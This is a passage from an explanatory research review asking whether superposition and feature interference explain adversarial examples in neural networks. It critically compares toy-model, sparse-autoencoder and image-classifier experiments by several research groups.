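Stevinson and colleagues avoided the problem of the missing label by giving a toy network a classification task. Each input number counts as evidence for one of several classes, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. The network compresses the input into a few dimensions and computes a logit for each class. Because the researchers knew the labeling rule, they could recompute the correct class after every attack. They counted an attack as successful only if the network's prediction changed and the correct class did not.

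Suppose, for example, that there are four classes with one input number each, and a two-dimensional network gives them the directions right, up, left and down. The logits are then x₁ − x₃, x₂ − x₄, x₃ − x₁ and x₄ − x₂. For the input (1.00, 0.90, 0, 0), the first two logits are 1.00 and 0.90, so the network correctly chooses the first class. An attacker changes three of the numbers by 0.04 to get (0.96, 0.94, 0.04, 0). The first class still has the largest input, but the first two logits are now 0.92 and 0.94, so the network chooses the second. The third class was never a plausible answer, but raising its input lowered the first logit from 0.96 to 0.92, which was enough to change the result. A four-dimensional network could give each class its own dimension, and its first two logits would then be 0.96 and 0.94, so it would still choose the first class.

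When Stevinson and colleagues gave the network as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any budget they tried. Any perturbation large enough to change the answer also changed the correct class. They then held the number of dimensions fixed and added classes. The table shows robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2:

| Network | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
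|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Adding classes could make the task harder for reasons unrelated to interference, because the two classes with the most evidence will tend to be closer together. That may be why the uncompressed network with five classes scored lower than the one with two. But it can't explain most of the fall in accuracy, because a network with ten classes in five dimensions kept 87.2% accuracy, while one with eight classes in two dimensions kept only 11.1%. The ratio of classes to dimensions isn't the only factor either, since at four classes per dimension the wider network was three times as accurate under attack.

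In another test, the researchers forced one class direction to stay at right angles to all the others during training. Attacks that switched the answer between two of the remaining classes left the inputs of the isolated class unchanged. A general weakness of small networks would not obviously explain why those inputs were unchanged.

These experiments are the clearest evidence that interference can produce genuine adversarial examples. They also show more directly than the autoencoder results that compression is harmful, because the researchers could check the correct answer. But the main version of the network has no non-linear units, so it is also a linear classifier, and the experiments don't separate the effects of interference from those of linearity.

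Nor does every network with more classes than dimensions have this weakness. With three classes at 120° in two dimensions, and one input number each, the logit of class i is

xᵢ − ½(the sum of the other two) = 1.5xᵢ − 0.5(x₁ + x₂ + x₃).

The last term is the same for all three classes, so the class with the most evidence always has the largest logit. Every class interferes with every other, yet no adversarial example exists. Interference helps an attacker in this task only if it affects the competing classes unequally.

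In a related example, Stevinson and colleagues compare two networks that each represent three classes in two dimensions. The directions for the first two classes are at right angles in both networks, and only the third direction differs. In the first network, the third direction lies halfway between the other two, so raising the third input raises both of their logits by the same amount, which doesn't help an attacker switch between them. In the second network, the third direction lies halfway between the first direction and the opposite of the second direction, so lowering the third input lowers the first logit and raises the second. An attacker can use this to switch the prediction from the first class to the second. Differences like this could be why Gorton and Lewis found models that were more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest.

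### From one layer to many

The toy models compress their input once, whereas a deep network may store features in superposition at many layers. Gorton and Lewis propose that the disturbances build up from layer to layer. An attacker makes small changes to the input, which activate unwanted features at one layer through interference. These activations pass to the next layer and cause interference there too if the attacker has chosen the changes well.

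The same evenly spread directions show how fast this could happen. A perturbation along a row of WᵀW changes the full list of readouts by M/d times the perturbation's own size, measured in ℓ2 norm. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, a perturbation of 0.1 changes the readouts by 0.5. With nothing between the layers, a second identical layer would increase that change to 2.5, and a third to 12.5. These figures are upper limits for a chain of linear layers. ReLUs and negative biases remove much of the interference, and a trained network has different weights at each layer. None of the toy experiments tests the build-up, because each has only one compression step.

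*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note from the AI company Anthropic, describes how superposition affects the connections between layers. It treats WᵀW as a table of connections from input features to output features. In the original toy model, the task is to copy each feature, so the ideal table has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The compressed model also has off-diagonal connections, called interference weights. These connections carry signals but don't help with the task, and removing them would generally leave the loss the same or lower it.

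One way to recognise interference weights is to compare two models trained from different random starts. Olah and colleagues did this with 100 features in 20 dimensions, each active 2% of the time. The useful connections were clearly positive in both models, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. (They stopped training early, because the results then looked more like those from a real language model. With longer training the interference weights became more regular, but they still differed between the models.)

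Useful connections in a real network do more than copy features. Olah and colleagues therefore trained a model with 128 features in 16 dimensions to compute ReLU(Ax + v), where the matrix A connects different features and v is a constant. Some useful connections were now as small as the interference weights, so deleting every small weight would also have deleted part of the intended computation.

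In the note, Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples. They did not attack any of their models, and they ask readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting. But their definition suggests a direct test. A researcher would expand a network so that every feature had its own unit, then delete only the interference weights. If the hypothesis is right, the attacks described here should stop working while the useful computation remains. This is currently feasible only for small models, because the number of connections grows with the square of the number of features, and Anthropic already trains tools that extract tens of millions of features from a language model.

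## Is there evidence of interference in real image classifiers?

Large image classifiers usually have overlapping class directions. A ResNet18 trained on ImageNet computes 1,000 logits from 512 numbers, as Stevinson and colleagues point out, and 1,000 directions can't all be at right angles in 512 dimensions. An attacker can exploit this interference but may not need it, because the same architecture trained on CIFAR-10 has 512 dimensions for only ten classes and is still easy to fool. If interference makes the CIFAR-10 network vulnerable, it must arise between the unlabelled features of the hidden layers, and researchers have to find those features before they can test this.

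### Looking for hidden features

The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Researchers record a layer's activations x on many images, then train the SAE to rebuild them from a longer list of numbers z, most of which are zero for any one image:

z = ReLU(Wx + b),  x′ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_D·d_D.

Each dᵢ is a direction in the layer, and zᵢ is the strength of that feature. There are often at least 8 times as many features as entries in x. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′. For some SAEs, the training loss also includes a penalty proportional to the sum of the zᵢ, which pushes weak features to zero. A TopK SAE instead keeps the k strongest features and discards the rest. If the network stores features in superposition, the dᵢ should ideally match the directions of those features.

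Gorton and Lewis trained SAEs on existing ResNet18 networks, which had been trained on ImageNet normally or adversarially with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. With k set to 8, 16 or 32, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of more robust networks with less error. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign that robust networks have less superposition. A network with more superposition has more features for the SAE to learn and more of them active on each image, so the SAE should make larger errors.

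They say they have no hypothesis for what else could lower the error, but a TopK SAE's error can also fall because fewer features are active at once, which can happen without any superposition. Suppose a layer has 512 neurons and 512 features, each with its own neuron. If 100 features are active on every image, an SAE with k = 16 has to discard 84 of them. If adversarial training leaves only 10 active, the SAE can rebuild the activations perfectly, even though neither network has any interference. Shi and colleagues also warn that untested confounds weaken the link between this proxy and the number of features or their interference.

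The same pattern appears in a language model. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) continued training GPT-2 Small from one checkpoint, both with and without attacks on the vectors that represent its input tokens. Adversarial training reduced the loss added by an attack from 1.642 to 0.362 (78%), but the SAE's reconstruction error fell by only 2.65%. On a task where the model must identify which of two named people received something, the number of active SAE features fell from 1,612 to 1,196 (26%).

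Elimadi confirmed the trend without an SAE by showing that the variance of the activations falls more steeply from one principal direction to the next in more robust models. The trend is therefore less likely to be an artefact of SAE training, but this doesn't show that superposition decreased. Bereska and colleagues point out that a layer with N neurons has at most N principal directions, however many features it stores. SAEs could also rebuild the activations of robust models more accurately simply because the variance is concentrated in fewer directions.

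### More active features under attack

If attacks work through interference, attacked images should activate more features than clean ones. Gorton and Lewis counted active SAE features in ResNet18 on 100,000 images per condition. The averages below match the second version of their paper, which fixed a plotting error that had exaggerated the difference between clean and attacked images.

| Part of the network | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
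|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

PGD nearly triples the count in the last stage, while FGSM raises it by less than 2%. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a multi-step attack is better at exploiting interference that has built up over several layers. This fits their proposal that disturbances grow from layer to layer.

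The FGSM column is harder to explain. FGSM is weaker than PGD, but it often fools ordinary networks. If it fooled this ResNet18, the network can give wrong answers with almost no increase in active features. But Gorton and Lewis don't report how often either attack succeeded, so FGSM may have failed more often than PGD. A count can also miss a change in which features are active. An attack that switched off 50 features and turned on 50 others would leave the total at 126.

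PGD could also inflate the count because it keeps raising the loss after the answer has changed, so the last stage can end up with activations unlike those of any photograph. Some of the 225 extra features could then come from the extra steps and be unrelated to why the network first made a mistake. Stopping PGD as soon as the answer changes and recounting the features would help separate these possibilities.

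### Can we trust an SAE on attacked images?

An SAE trained on clean images may represent unusual activations poorly, whether or not an attacker produced them. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that unfamiliar text activates more SAE features in language models and often increases the reconstruction error. In GPT-2, adding typos to more of the words was enough to activate spurious features. *Sparsity as a Key* (2026) uses a similar effect in vision transformers to detect unfamiliar images, which disrupt the pattern of SAE features. A higher count of active features is therefore not specific to adversarial attacks.

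The SAE can also have interference of its own. It reads thousands of features from a few hundred neurons, so its readout directions must overlap even if the network's own features don't. Elimadi cites evidence from language models that small changes to an input can alter which features an SAE detects while barely changing the activations it reads. An attack on the classifier could also alter which features the SAE detects, as a side effect.

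Stevinson and colleagues ran a useful check on CLIP, using existing SAEs that expand its 768 activations into 49,152 features. They collected 10,000 images that the model classified correctly until an attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.02, or about 5/255, changed its answer. They then replaced the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction and let the rest of the network run as usual. The table shows the model's accuracy:

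| Input | No SAE | SAE at layer 2 | SAE at layer 5 | SAE at layer 8 | SAE at layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 86% |
| Attacked | 0% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 11% |
| Random noise | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 85% |

If the SAEs could represent only what they had learned from clean images, they should have filtered out the attack and restored the correct answers. At layers 2, 5 and 8 they almost never did, so the reconstructions contained whatever had misled the network. The evidence is weaker at layer 11, where the SAE restored the correct answer for 11% of attacked images but introduced errors on 14% of clean ones. Layer 11 is the encoder's final layer, and Gorton and Lewis found their largest effect in the final stage of ResNet18.

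The check shows that the SAE's reconstruction preserves the attack, but the list of active features could still be wrong. An SAE might approximate an unfamiliar activation by combining many features that the network never uses. The noise row at least shows that the SAEs don't fail on every altered image, because accuracy was about the same on noisy images as on clean ones at every layer. Stevinson and colleagues also plotted how many features clean, attacked and noisy images activated and how far those features overlapped. They describe the plots as exploratory and draw no firm conclusion from them.

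Gorton and Lewis don't report a control using random noise. Even noise with the same pixel budget would be a weak test, because it hardly changes activations in the later layers of a network. A better control would be a set of unattacked images whose last-stage activations are as unusual as those produced by PGD. If those images also activated about 350 features, the increase would be weak evidence of interference.

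### Attacks on a narrowed final layer

Stevinson and colleagues avoided these problems in their main image experiments by studying only the class directions, which they could read from the final layer's weights. They trained vision transformers from scratch with a narrow layer of m neurons just before the k class logits. As m gets smaller, the class directions have to overlap more.

For each successful attack, they compared two lists that each contain one number per class. The latent attack profile uses only the final layer's weights. For an attack that moves an image from class s to class t, its entry for class c is

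r_c = w_c · (w_t − w_s),

where w_c is the direction of class c. If the attack moves the activations in the narrow layer straight along w_t − w_s, then r_c is proportional to the change in the logit of class c. The input attack profile estimates the effect of the real pixel perturbation δ on the same logit:

a_c = g_c(x) · δ,

where g_c(x) is the gradient of the logit with respect to the pixels.

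Suppose a two-neuron layer represents "truck" as (1, 0), "car" as (0, 1), "ship" as (0.6, 0.8) and "horse" as (0.8, −0.6). An attack from truck to car moves the activations along (−1, 1). Its latent profile is 0.2 for ship and −1.4 for horse, so the attack should also slightly raise the ship logit and greatly lower the horse logit. Stevinson and colleagues show a real truck-to-car attack whose perturbation also pushed towards ship and away from horse.

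They calculated the correlation between the two profiles for each attack, leaving out the source and target classes because any successful attack would make those entries agree. The table shows the average correlations at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. For CIFAR-10, the columns correspond to layers of 2, 3, 5 and 10 neurons.

| Network and dataset | m/k = 0.2 | m/k = 0.3 | m/k = 0.5 | m/k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
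| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| MLP-Mixer, CIFAR-10 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| MLP-Mixer, CIFAR-100 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

The correlation falls as the layer widens in all three architectures. The ResNet-50 results on CIFAR-10 help rule out poor accuracy as the cause, because clean accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 97.2% at every width. The vision transformer's results alone would have left that possibility open, because its accuracy fell from 89.3% with ten neurons to 58.7% with two. The difference between widths is smaller under stronger attacks. At 8/255, the vision transformer's correlation was 0.78 with two neurons and 0.30 with ten.

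Stevinson and colleagues measured interference as the average absolute cosine between pairs of class directions. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, it fell from 0.61 at width 2 to 0.12 at width 10. Ten directions spaced evenly around a circle would give 0.61, and ten directions spread as far apart as possible, with the same angle between every pair, would give 0.11.

The second arrangement would explain why the correlation nearly disappears at width 10. If the directions have equal lengths and every pair has the same dot product, then w_c · w_t equals w_c · w_s for every other class c, and r_c is zero. The latent profile then predicts no side effects, so any correlation can only come from small departures from this arrangement. The toy network with three classes at 120° was robust for the same reason.

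These experiments show that when class directions are crowded, their geometry predicts which other logits an attack will move. Part of this correlation may follow from the chain rule, because the gradient of every logit passes through the same class directions. The correlation also doesn't show whether moving the other logits makes the attack easier. Lowering the horse logit doesn't help an attacker turn a truck into a car unless the classifier might otherwise have chosen "horse".

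The effect also appears without an added narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers that kept their usual 384-dimensional final representation, but increased the weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. They measured the effective dimension as the number of principal directions needed to explain 95% of the variance.

| Weight decay | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
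|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension | 29 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Correlation between profiles | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They conclude that standard regularisation may inadvertently create adversarial vulnerabilities. This experiment doesn't establish that, because they report no accuracy under attack for it. More weight decay made the side effects easier to predict, but it might have left the networks equally easy to fool. The effective dimension also doesn't fully determine the correlation, which was 0.40 at an effective dimension of 10 but 0.16 in the network with an actual ten-neuron layer.

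### Less interference without more robustness

Stevinson and colleagues do report accuracy under attack for the vision transformers with narrowed layers on CIFAR-10. They wanted to know whether narrow networks were fragile simply because they had less capacity, so they also tested them on images with ordinary corruptions such as blur, noise and simulated weather. The last column of this table adds the interference they measured at each width:

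| Width of narrow layer | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Accuracy under PGD, ε = 2/255 | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% | 0.61 |
| 3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% | 0.43 |
| 5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% | 0.23 |
| 10 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% | 0.12 |

They argue that the vulnerability is not a general effect of low capacity, because accuracy under attack did not fall along with clean accuracy and accuracy on corrupted images. It stayed low at every width, which they consider consistent with a specific geometric weakness.

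The same results fit poorly with the interference account. Interference between class directions fell about fivefold as the layer widened, but accuracy under attack rose by only 2.3 percentage points. Clean accuracy rose by 31.5 points, which could easily account for that small gain. Among images that the network classified correctly before the attack, about 20% were still classified correctly afterwards at width 2 and 15% at width 10, so by this measure the network with the least interference was slightly more fragile. In the toy classifier, by contrast, packing more classes into two dimensions made it much easier to fool.

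The most direct reading is that interference in the final layer doesn't determine the overall vulnerability of these networks. The earlier layers stay the same size when the final layer's width changes, and they may contain a weakness that an attacker can exploit with a smaller perturbation. That weakness could be interference between hidden features or something else. Stevinson and colleagues themselves say that superposition may be secondary in networks with enough capacity.

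However, the scores are too close to the 10% expected from guessing to settle the matter. Suppose the typical image needed a change of 0.5/255 to fool the two-neuron network and 1.5/255 to fool the ten-neuron network. The second network would be three times as robust, yet both would fail at 2/255. Testing a range of smaller perturbations, or measuring the smallest one that succeeds on each image, would reveal such a difference. ResNet-50 would be the best network for this test because its clean accuracy barely depends on the width, but Stevinson and colleagues don't report its accuracy under attack.

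### Robust networks with more features

Elhage and colleagues predicted that making a network robust would require giving up superposition and representing fewer features. To test this in image classifiers, Bereska and colleagues needed a measure that works when nobody knows the true features. They start with an SAE and add up how strongly each feature responds over many inputs. If pᵢ is the share of the total response that belongs to feature i, the number of effective features is

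F = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

H is the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a total is divided. If four features each have a quarter of the response, F is 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6, since the three weak features count for less. Bereska and colleagues divide F by the number of neurons N to get ψ and define superposition as ψ above 1. They describe a layer with ψ = 2 as simulating twice as many neurons as it has.

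Bereska and colleagues validated their measure, F, on 100 toy models that each compressed 20 features into five neurons. The values they obtained through SAEs correlated at 0.94 with those calculated from the models' own weights. The older measure, based on squared weights, gave values between 0.1 and 0.7 when applied to the SAEs, while the correct range was 1 to 4. F still depends on the SAE's settings. With a weak sparsity penalty, it kept growing as the SAE's dictionary grew, because the SAE split single features into several parts. They therefore recommend comparing networks only under identical settings and not treating F as a literal count.

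They then adversarially trained networks of several sizes on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, varying the number of classes for the first two. Contrary to the prediction, adversarial training did not always reduce the number of effective features. With two classes, it raised the number to as much as twice the original. With ten classes, it usually lowered the number, by up to 60%, especially in early layers. The results shifted further towards reduction on Fashion-MNIST, which is harder than MNIST.

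Network size had the opposite effect. Single-hidden-layer networks with eight units or filters lost features regardless of the number of classes, while those with 512 units or 64 filters gained features even with ten classes. In ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, adversarial training cut the effective features in early layers by up to half, left the middle layers roughly unchanged and increased those in the last two stages by up to four times. When the researchers narrowed the network to a quarter of its width, the increase in the later layers disappeared.

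Bereska and colleagues describe two regimes that depend on how demanding the task is relative to the network's capacity. In the abundance regime, the network has spare capacity and adds features that may help it resist attacks. In the scarcity regime, it lacks the capacity for extra features and keeps fewer, which may interfere less. Some of their results don't fit this account, and they don't explain why. With three classes, mild adversarial training increased the number of features, while stronger training reduced it below the starting point. Some networks trained on two classes also had fewer features than those trained on three.

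They write in their abstract that the increases contradict the hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability. If F measures superposition well, the increases do contradict the prediction that robustness always requires less superposition. But superposition could still make ordinary networks fragile if adversarial training protects them in some other way. For example, it might rearrange their features so that the interference does less harm, as Gorton and Lewis suspect it did in their toy models.

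More effective features also don't necessarily mean more superposition. Bereska and colleagues report the changes caused by adversarial training relative to each network's original count. A layer whose ψ rose from 0.2 to 0.8 would have four times as many effective features, but still fewer than it has neurons, so by their definition it would have no superposition. Values this low do occur, such as the ψ of about 0.3 they measured in a transformer built to reverse short sequences. To know whether the fourfold increase in ResNet18 added interference, we would need the absolute values, and even those depend on the SAE.

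### Why do the two ResNet18 studies disagree?

Gorton and Lewis conclude that adversarial training reduces superposition in ResNet18, while Bereska and colleagues found that it can greatly increase the number of effective features in the same type of network. Both measurements could be correct, because a TopK SAE's error depends largely on how many features each image activates, while the entropy measure depends on how many features share the total response across the dataset.

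Consider a hypothetical layer of 50 neurons that stores 100 equally used features, 30 of which are active on a typical image. If adversarial training changed this to 400 equally used features, with only five active on each image, a TopK SAE with k = 8 would no longer have to discard 22 active features, so its error should fall. Gorton and Lewis would therefore report less superposition, while Bereska and colleagues would report more because F would rise from 100 to 400.

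In this example, the entropy measure reflects superposition better, since the layer stores four times as many features. If the directions were evenly spread, then by the toy-model formula √(M/d), an attacker who controlled the features directly could move a readout twice as far as before. Ordinary images would still cause less interference, because they activate so few features at once.

The size of the activations could also affect the comparison. If every activation in a layer doubles, an SAE's squared error becomes four times as large but its sparsity penalty only doubles. The same penalty setting then counts half as much relative to the error, so the SAE may use more features. Gorton and Lewis standardised each network's activations before training their SAEs. Bereska and colleagues describe no such step, so some of the increase they found could come from a change in scale.

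The findings may also differ because the tasks did. Gorton and Lewis used ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, while Bereska and colleagues used CIFAR-10, with ten. The same architecture could be in the scarcity regime on ImageNet and in the abundance regime on CIFAR-10, in which case both findings would be correct even if the two measures agreed. Elimadi's result could fit this pattern too, since a small language model trained on general web text probably has little spare capacity.

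The two ResNet18 studies differ in dataset, measure and treatment of the activations, so we can't tell from their results alone which difference matters. Applying both measures to the same networks would show whether the measures disagree. Training one architecture on ImageNet subsets with 10, 100 and 1,000 classes would test whether the increase in features becomes a reduction as the task gets harder.

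## Is interference more than linearity inside the network?

Stevinson and colleagues say their account refines the linearity one. In their view, linearity lets an attacker follow the gradient, but the arrangement of features determines which directions are sensitive. Their theory starts from a fully linear network, so we can work out exactly what the arrangement adds.

### The best attack on a linear network

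Their toy classifier compresses an input x into h = W_e x, then computes the logit of class c as z_c = w_c · h. To switch the answer from class s to class t, an attacker has to raise the margin z_t − z_s, which equals (w_t − w_s) · h. A perturbation δ changes h by W_e δ, so it changes the margin by

(w_t − w_s) · W_e δ = g · δ, where g = W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s).

The dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths, and equals it only when they point in the same direction. With an ℓ2 budget of ε, the best attack is therefore parallel to g and raises the margin by ε‖g‖ (Proposition 1 in the paper).

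The vector g is also the gradient of the margin with respect to the input. Any linear function rises fastest along its gradient, so the proposition holds for every linear network, with or without superposition. In the earlier example, four classes point right, up, left and down in two dimensions, and g for an attack from the first class to the second is (−1, 1, 1, −1). If each class had its own dimension, g would be (−1, 1, 0, 0). PGD should find the first vector in the network with superposition and the second in the network without it, matching the theory in both cases.

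This limits what the paper's main test can show. Stevinson and colleagues compared successful PGD perturbations with g and found average cosines of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions gave 0.00. These cosines show only that PGD follows the gradient of a linear function, though the paper concludes that PGD systematically exploits superposition geometry. The cosines are probably below 1 because untargeted PGD raises the loss, whose gradient mixes the margins of several wrong classes. Adding biases and a ReLU after the logits left the cosines for 30 and 90 classes at 0.96 and 0.92.

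Attacks that never compute a gradient also aligned with g, though less closely. With 90 classes, the cosine with g was 0.79 for SPSA, which estimates slopes by trial steps, and 0.55 for Square Attack, which searches at random. Some alignment is unavoidable here too, because an attack of size ε at an angle φ to g raises the margin by ε‖g‖cos φ, so a poorly aligned attack succeeds only on inputs already close to the boundary.

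A better comparison would use the direction that changes only the evidence for classes s and t, which is the best attack without interference. If 90 class directions were spread evenly over 30 dimensions and those of s and t were at right angles, the cosine between this direction and g would be 0.58. If PGD perturbations matched g much better than they matched this direction, that would show that the attack relies on the other 88 classes. The experiment that kept one class direction at right angles to the rest comes closer to such a test, because attacks between the other classes did not change that class's inputs.

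### The same identity in a deep network

Similar reasoning applies to the image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues computed a latent attack profile from the final layer's weights and an input profile from the real perturbation, then correlated the two. The analysis that follows is not in their paper.

Let J be the Jacobian of the last hidden layer, the table of rates at which each hidden number changes as each pixel changes. A small perturbation changes the hidden layer by about Jδ, so the gradient of the logit for class c is Jᵀw_c. The best small ℓ2 attack from s to t is proportional to Jᵀ(w_t − w_s), and the entry for class c in the input profile is

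a_c = (Jᵀw_c) · δ ∝ w_cᵀ JJᵀ (w_t − w_s).

The latent profile is r_c = w_c · (w_t − w_s). The two profiles match, up to scale, whenever JJᵀ is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, which means that pixel changes can push the hidden layer about equally far in every direction. (The experiments used ℓ∞ attacks, which keep only the sign of each gradient entry. If the entries behave like draws from a joint normal distribution, this multiplies the whole profile by roughly the same factor.)

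In the earlier truck-to-car example, the latent profile was 0.2 for ship and −1.4 for horse. If pixels could move the first hidden neuron twice as far as the second, JJᵀ would have 4 and 1 on its diagonal, and the input profile would be proportional to −1.6 for ship and −3.8 for horse. The attack would then lower the ship logit, even though the latent profile for ship is positive.

JJᵀ can stretch every direction nearly equally without much structure in the network. If J had independent random entries, with 3,072 pixel values and 10 hidden neurons, the stretch in every direction would be within about 12% of the average. In softmax regression, the "hidden layer" is the image itself, so J is the identity matrix. The two profiles of an ℓ2 attack then match perfectly, in a model with ten classes, 784 dimensions and no compression.

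In the narrowest CIFAR-10 transformer, the profiles have a correlation of 0.89. They would disagree if the layers between the pixels and the final weights distorted directions badly, so severe distortion is unlikely there. The correlations also show that an attack's side effects on other classes are predictable from the final layer's weights alone.

The correlation doesn't measure how fragile a network is. If JJᵀ is σ² times the identity, an ℓ2 attack of size ε raises the margin by εσ‖w_t − w_s‖, but σ cancels out of the correlation. A network could therefore become ten times steeper around every image, with the same clean scores, without changing the correlation. This is consistent with the finding that the correlation fell as the final layer widened while accuracy under attack barely changed.

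### What the arrangement explains

In the toy task, the correct choice between s and t depends only on which has more evidence. With one input number per class, the gradient of t's evidence minus s's is −1 for s, +1 for t and 0 for every other class. If g points in exactly this direction, an attacker can't change how the network ranks the two classes without also changing the correct ranking. If g points in any other direction, the attacker can use the discrepancy to change only the network's ranking.

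The cosine between the two directions measures how much the attacker gains. At a cosine of 0.5, following g closes the margin with half the perturbation that the attacker would need when changing only the evidence for s and t. For M directions of length one spread evenly over d dimensions, the cosine works out to

‖w_t − w_s‖ / √(2M/d).

The table below applies this comparison to small networks discussed earlier. The condition number is the largest singular value of W_e divided by its smallest non-zero one. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches different perpendicular directions.

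| Class directions | Rank | Condition number | Smallest cosine for any pair | Adversarial examples? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four classes in four dimensions, at right angles | 4 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Four classes in two dimensions: right, up, left, down | 2 | 1 | 0.71 | Yes |
| Three classes in two dimensions, at 120° | 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Three classes in two dimensions: 0°, 90°, 45° | 2 | 1.41 | 0.51 | Yes |
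| Three classes in two dimensions: 0°, 90°, −45° | 2 | 1.41 | 0.51 | Yes |

Stevinson and colleagues use the last two networks to argue that rank doesn't determine an attack. For an attack from the first class to the second, g is (−1, 1, 0) in the first of the two networks and (−1, 1, −√2) in the other. The third class contributes nothing to g in the first of these networks but half of its squared length in the other, where the attack also moves the margin √2 times as far for the same budget. The two networks have the same rank and the same singular values, so these can't explain the difference.

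The example covers only one pair of classes, and the first network is not safe in general. On the input (0.40, 1.00, 0), its logits for the second and third classes are 1.00 and 0.99, so it correctly chooses the second. If an attacker raises the first number to 0.44, the third logit becomes 1.02 and the network chooses the third class, for which the input has no evidence. The network with directions at 120° is stronger evidence against rank, because it represents three classes in two dimensions and has no adversarial examples.

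Interference therefore helps explain why the gradient points in the direction it does. The linearity account takes the weights as given and describes how far an attacker can move the output. The interference account adds that some of those weights respond to irrelevant evidence because the network had too few dimensions to keep the classes apart. Within a linear network, this makes it a more specific version of the linearity account.

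Interference can involve more than linearity when the network uses a non-linear unit to clean up its readouts. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) calls a feature's superposition linear if a linear decoder can recover the feature accurately, and non-linear if only a non-linear decoder can. The superposition of the two opposite features that Shi and colleagues analysed is non-linear, because no linear decoder recovers more than half of their variance.

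Suppose such a readout subtracts 0.3 and then applies a ReLU, and that 20 other features each overlap with it by 0.1. Raising all 20 by 0.1 adds only 0.2, so the output stays at zero. Raising them by 0.2 adds 0.4, and the output rises to 0.1. The gradient at the clean input is zero, so a linear approximation predicts no effect from a perturbation of any size. Elhage and colleagues' gradient attacks worked poorly for this reason. The experiments on narrowed image classifiers don't test this case, because they measure overlap between class logits, which have no ReLU after them.

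### Does softmax regression refute the account?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued for linearity partly on the grounds that it also explains adversarial examples in softmax regression. This model has ten class directions in 784 dimensions and no hidden layer, so it compresses nothing. Like logistic regression, it is therefore a counterexample to the claim that superposition is necessary for adversarial examples.

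Features can also overlap in the pixels. A 3 and a 7 share a top stroke, so a readout for one picks up part of the other, and there are more possible strokes than pixels. This overlap comes from the shapes of the digits, not from anything a network learned. A defender of the superposition account could count it as superposition, but then almost any case of a classifier putting weight on the wrong pixels would also count, and the account would no longer be distinctive.

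The best reply uses Tanay and Griffin's objection that the visible perturbations needed to fool a linear digit classifier are a different problem from the faint ones that fool deep networks. Fragility is also harder to explain in deep networks because, as Goodfellow and colleagues note, a network with enough hidden units can represent a function that stays constant around each training image and still gives different images different answers, which a linear model can't do. A shortage of dimensions might partly explain why training doesn't find such a function.

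This reply defends only the narrower claim that superposition is necessary for faint perturbations to work. Tanay and Griffin's own counterexample is a linear SVM, with two classes and no hidden layer, that had to fit images of pure noise and failed under barely visible static. Because the images were artificial, this is weak evidence about what makes photograph classifiers fragile. It does disprove the claim of necessity, but Stevinson and colleagues don't make that claim.

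### Low-rank weights

Squeezing many classes through a narrow layer also gives the network a low-rank weight matrix, and other researchers have blamed low rank itself for adversarial vulnerability. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) argue that compressible networks concentrate their weight in a few directions. Suppose the squared entries of a 100 × 100 matrix sum to 100. If the matrix stretches all 100 directions equally, each singular value is 1. If it stretches only four directions, all equally, each of their singular values is 5, so a perturbation along one of them has five times the effect. For ℓ∞ attacks, the corresponding danger is weight concentrated in a few neurons. Barsbey and colleagues prove upper bounds on a network's sensitivity based on these forms of concentration, and found in experiments that the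 vulnerability persisted under adversarial training.

Low-rank training can make this worse. According to *Robust low-rank training via approximate orthonormal constraints* (2023), the remaining singular values grow very large to make up for the missing parameters. In *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks* (2025), one layer of the image classifier VGG16 had singular values from 0.82 to 2.78 when compressed to rank 64, compared with 0.94 to 1.86 in the ordinary network. Both papers present methods meant to restore robustness by controlling the spread of the singular values while keeping the rank low.

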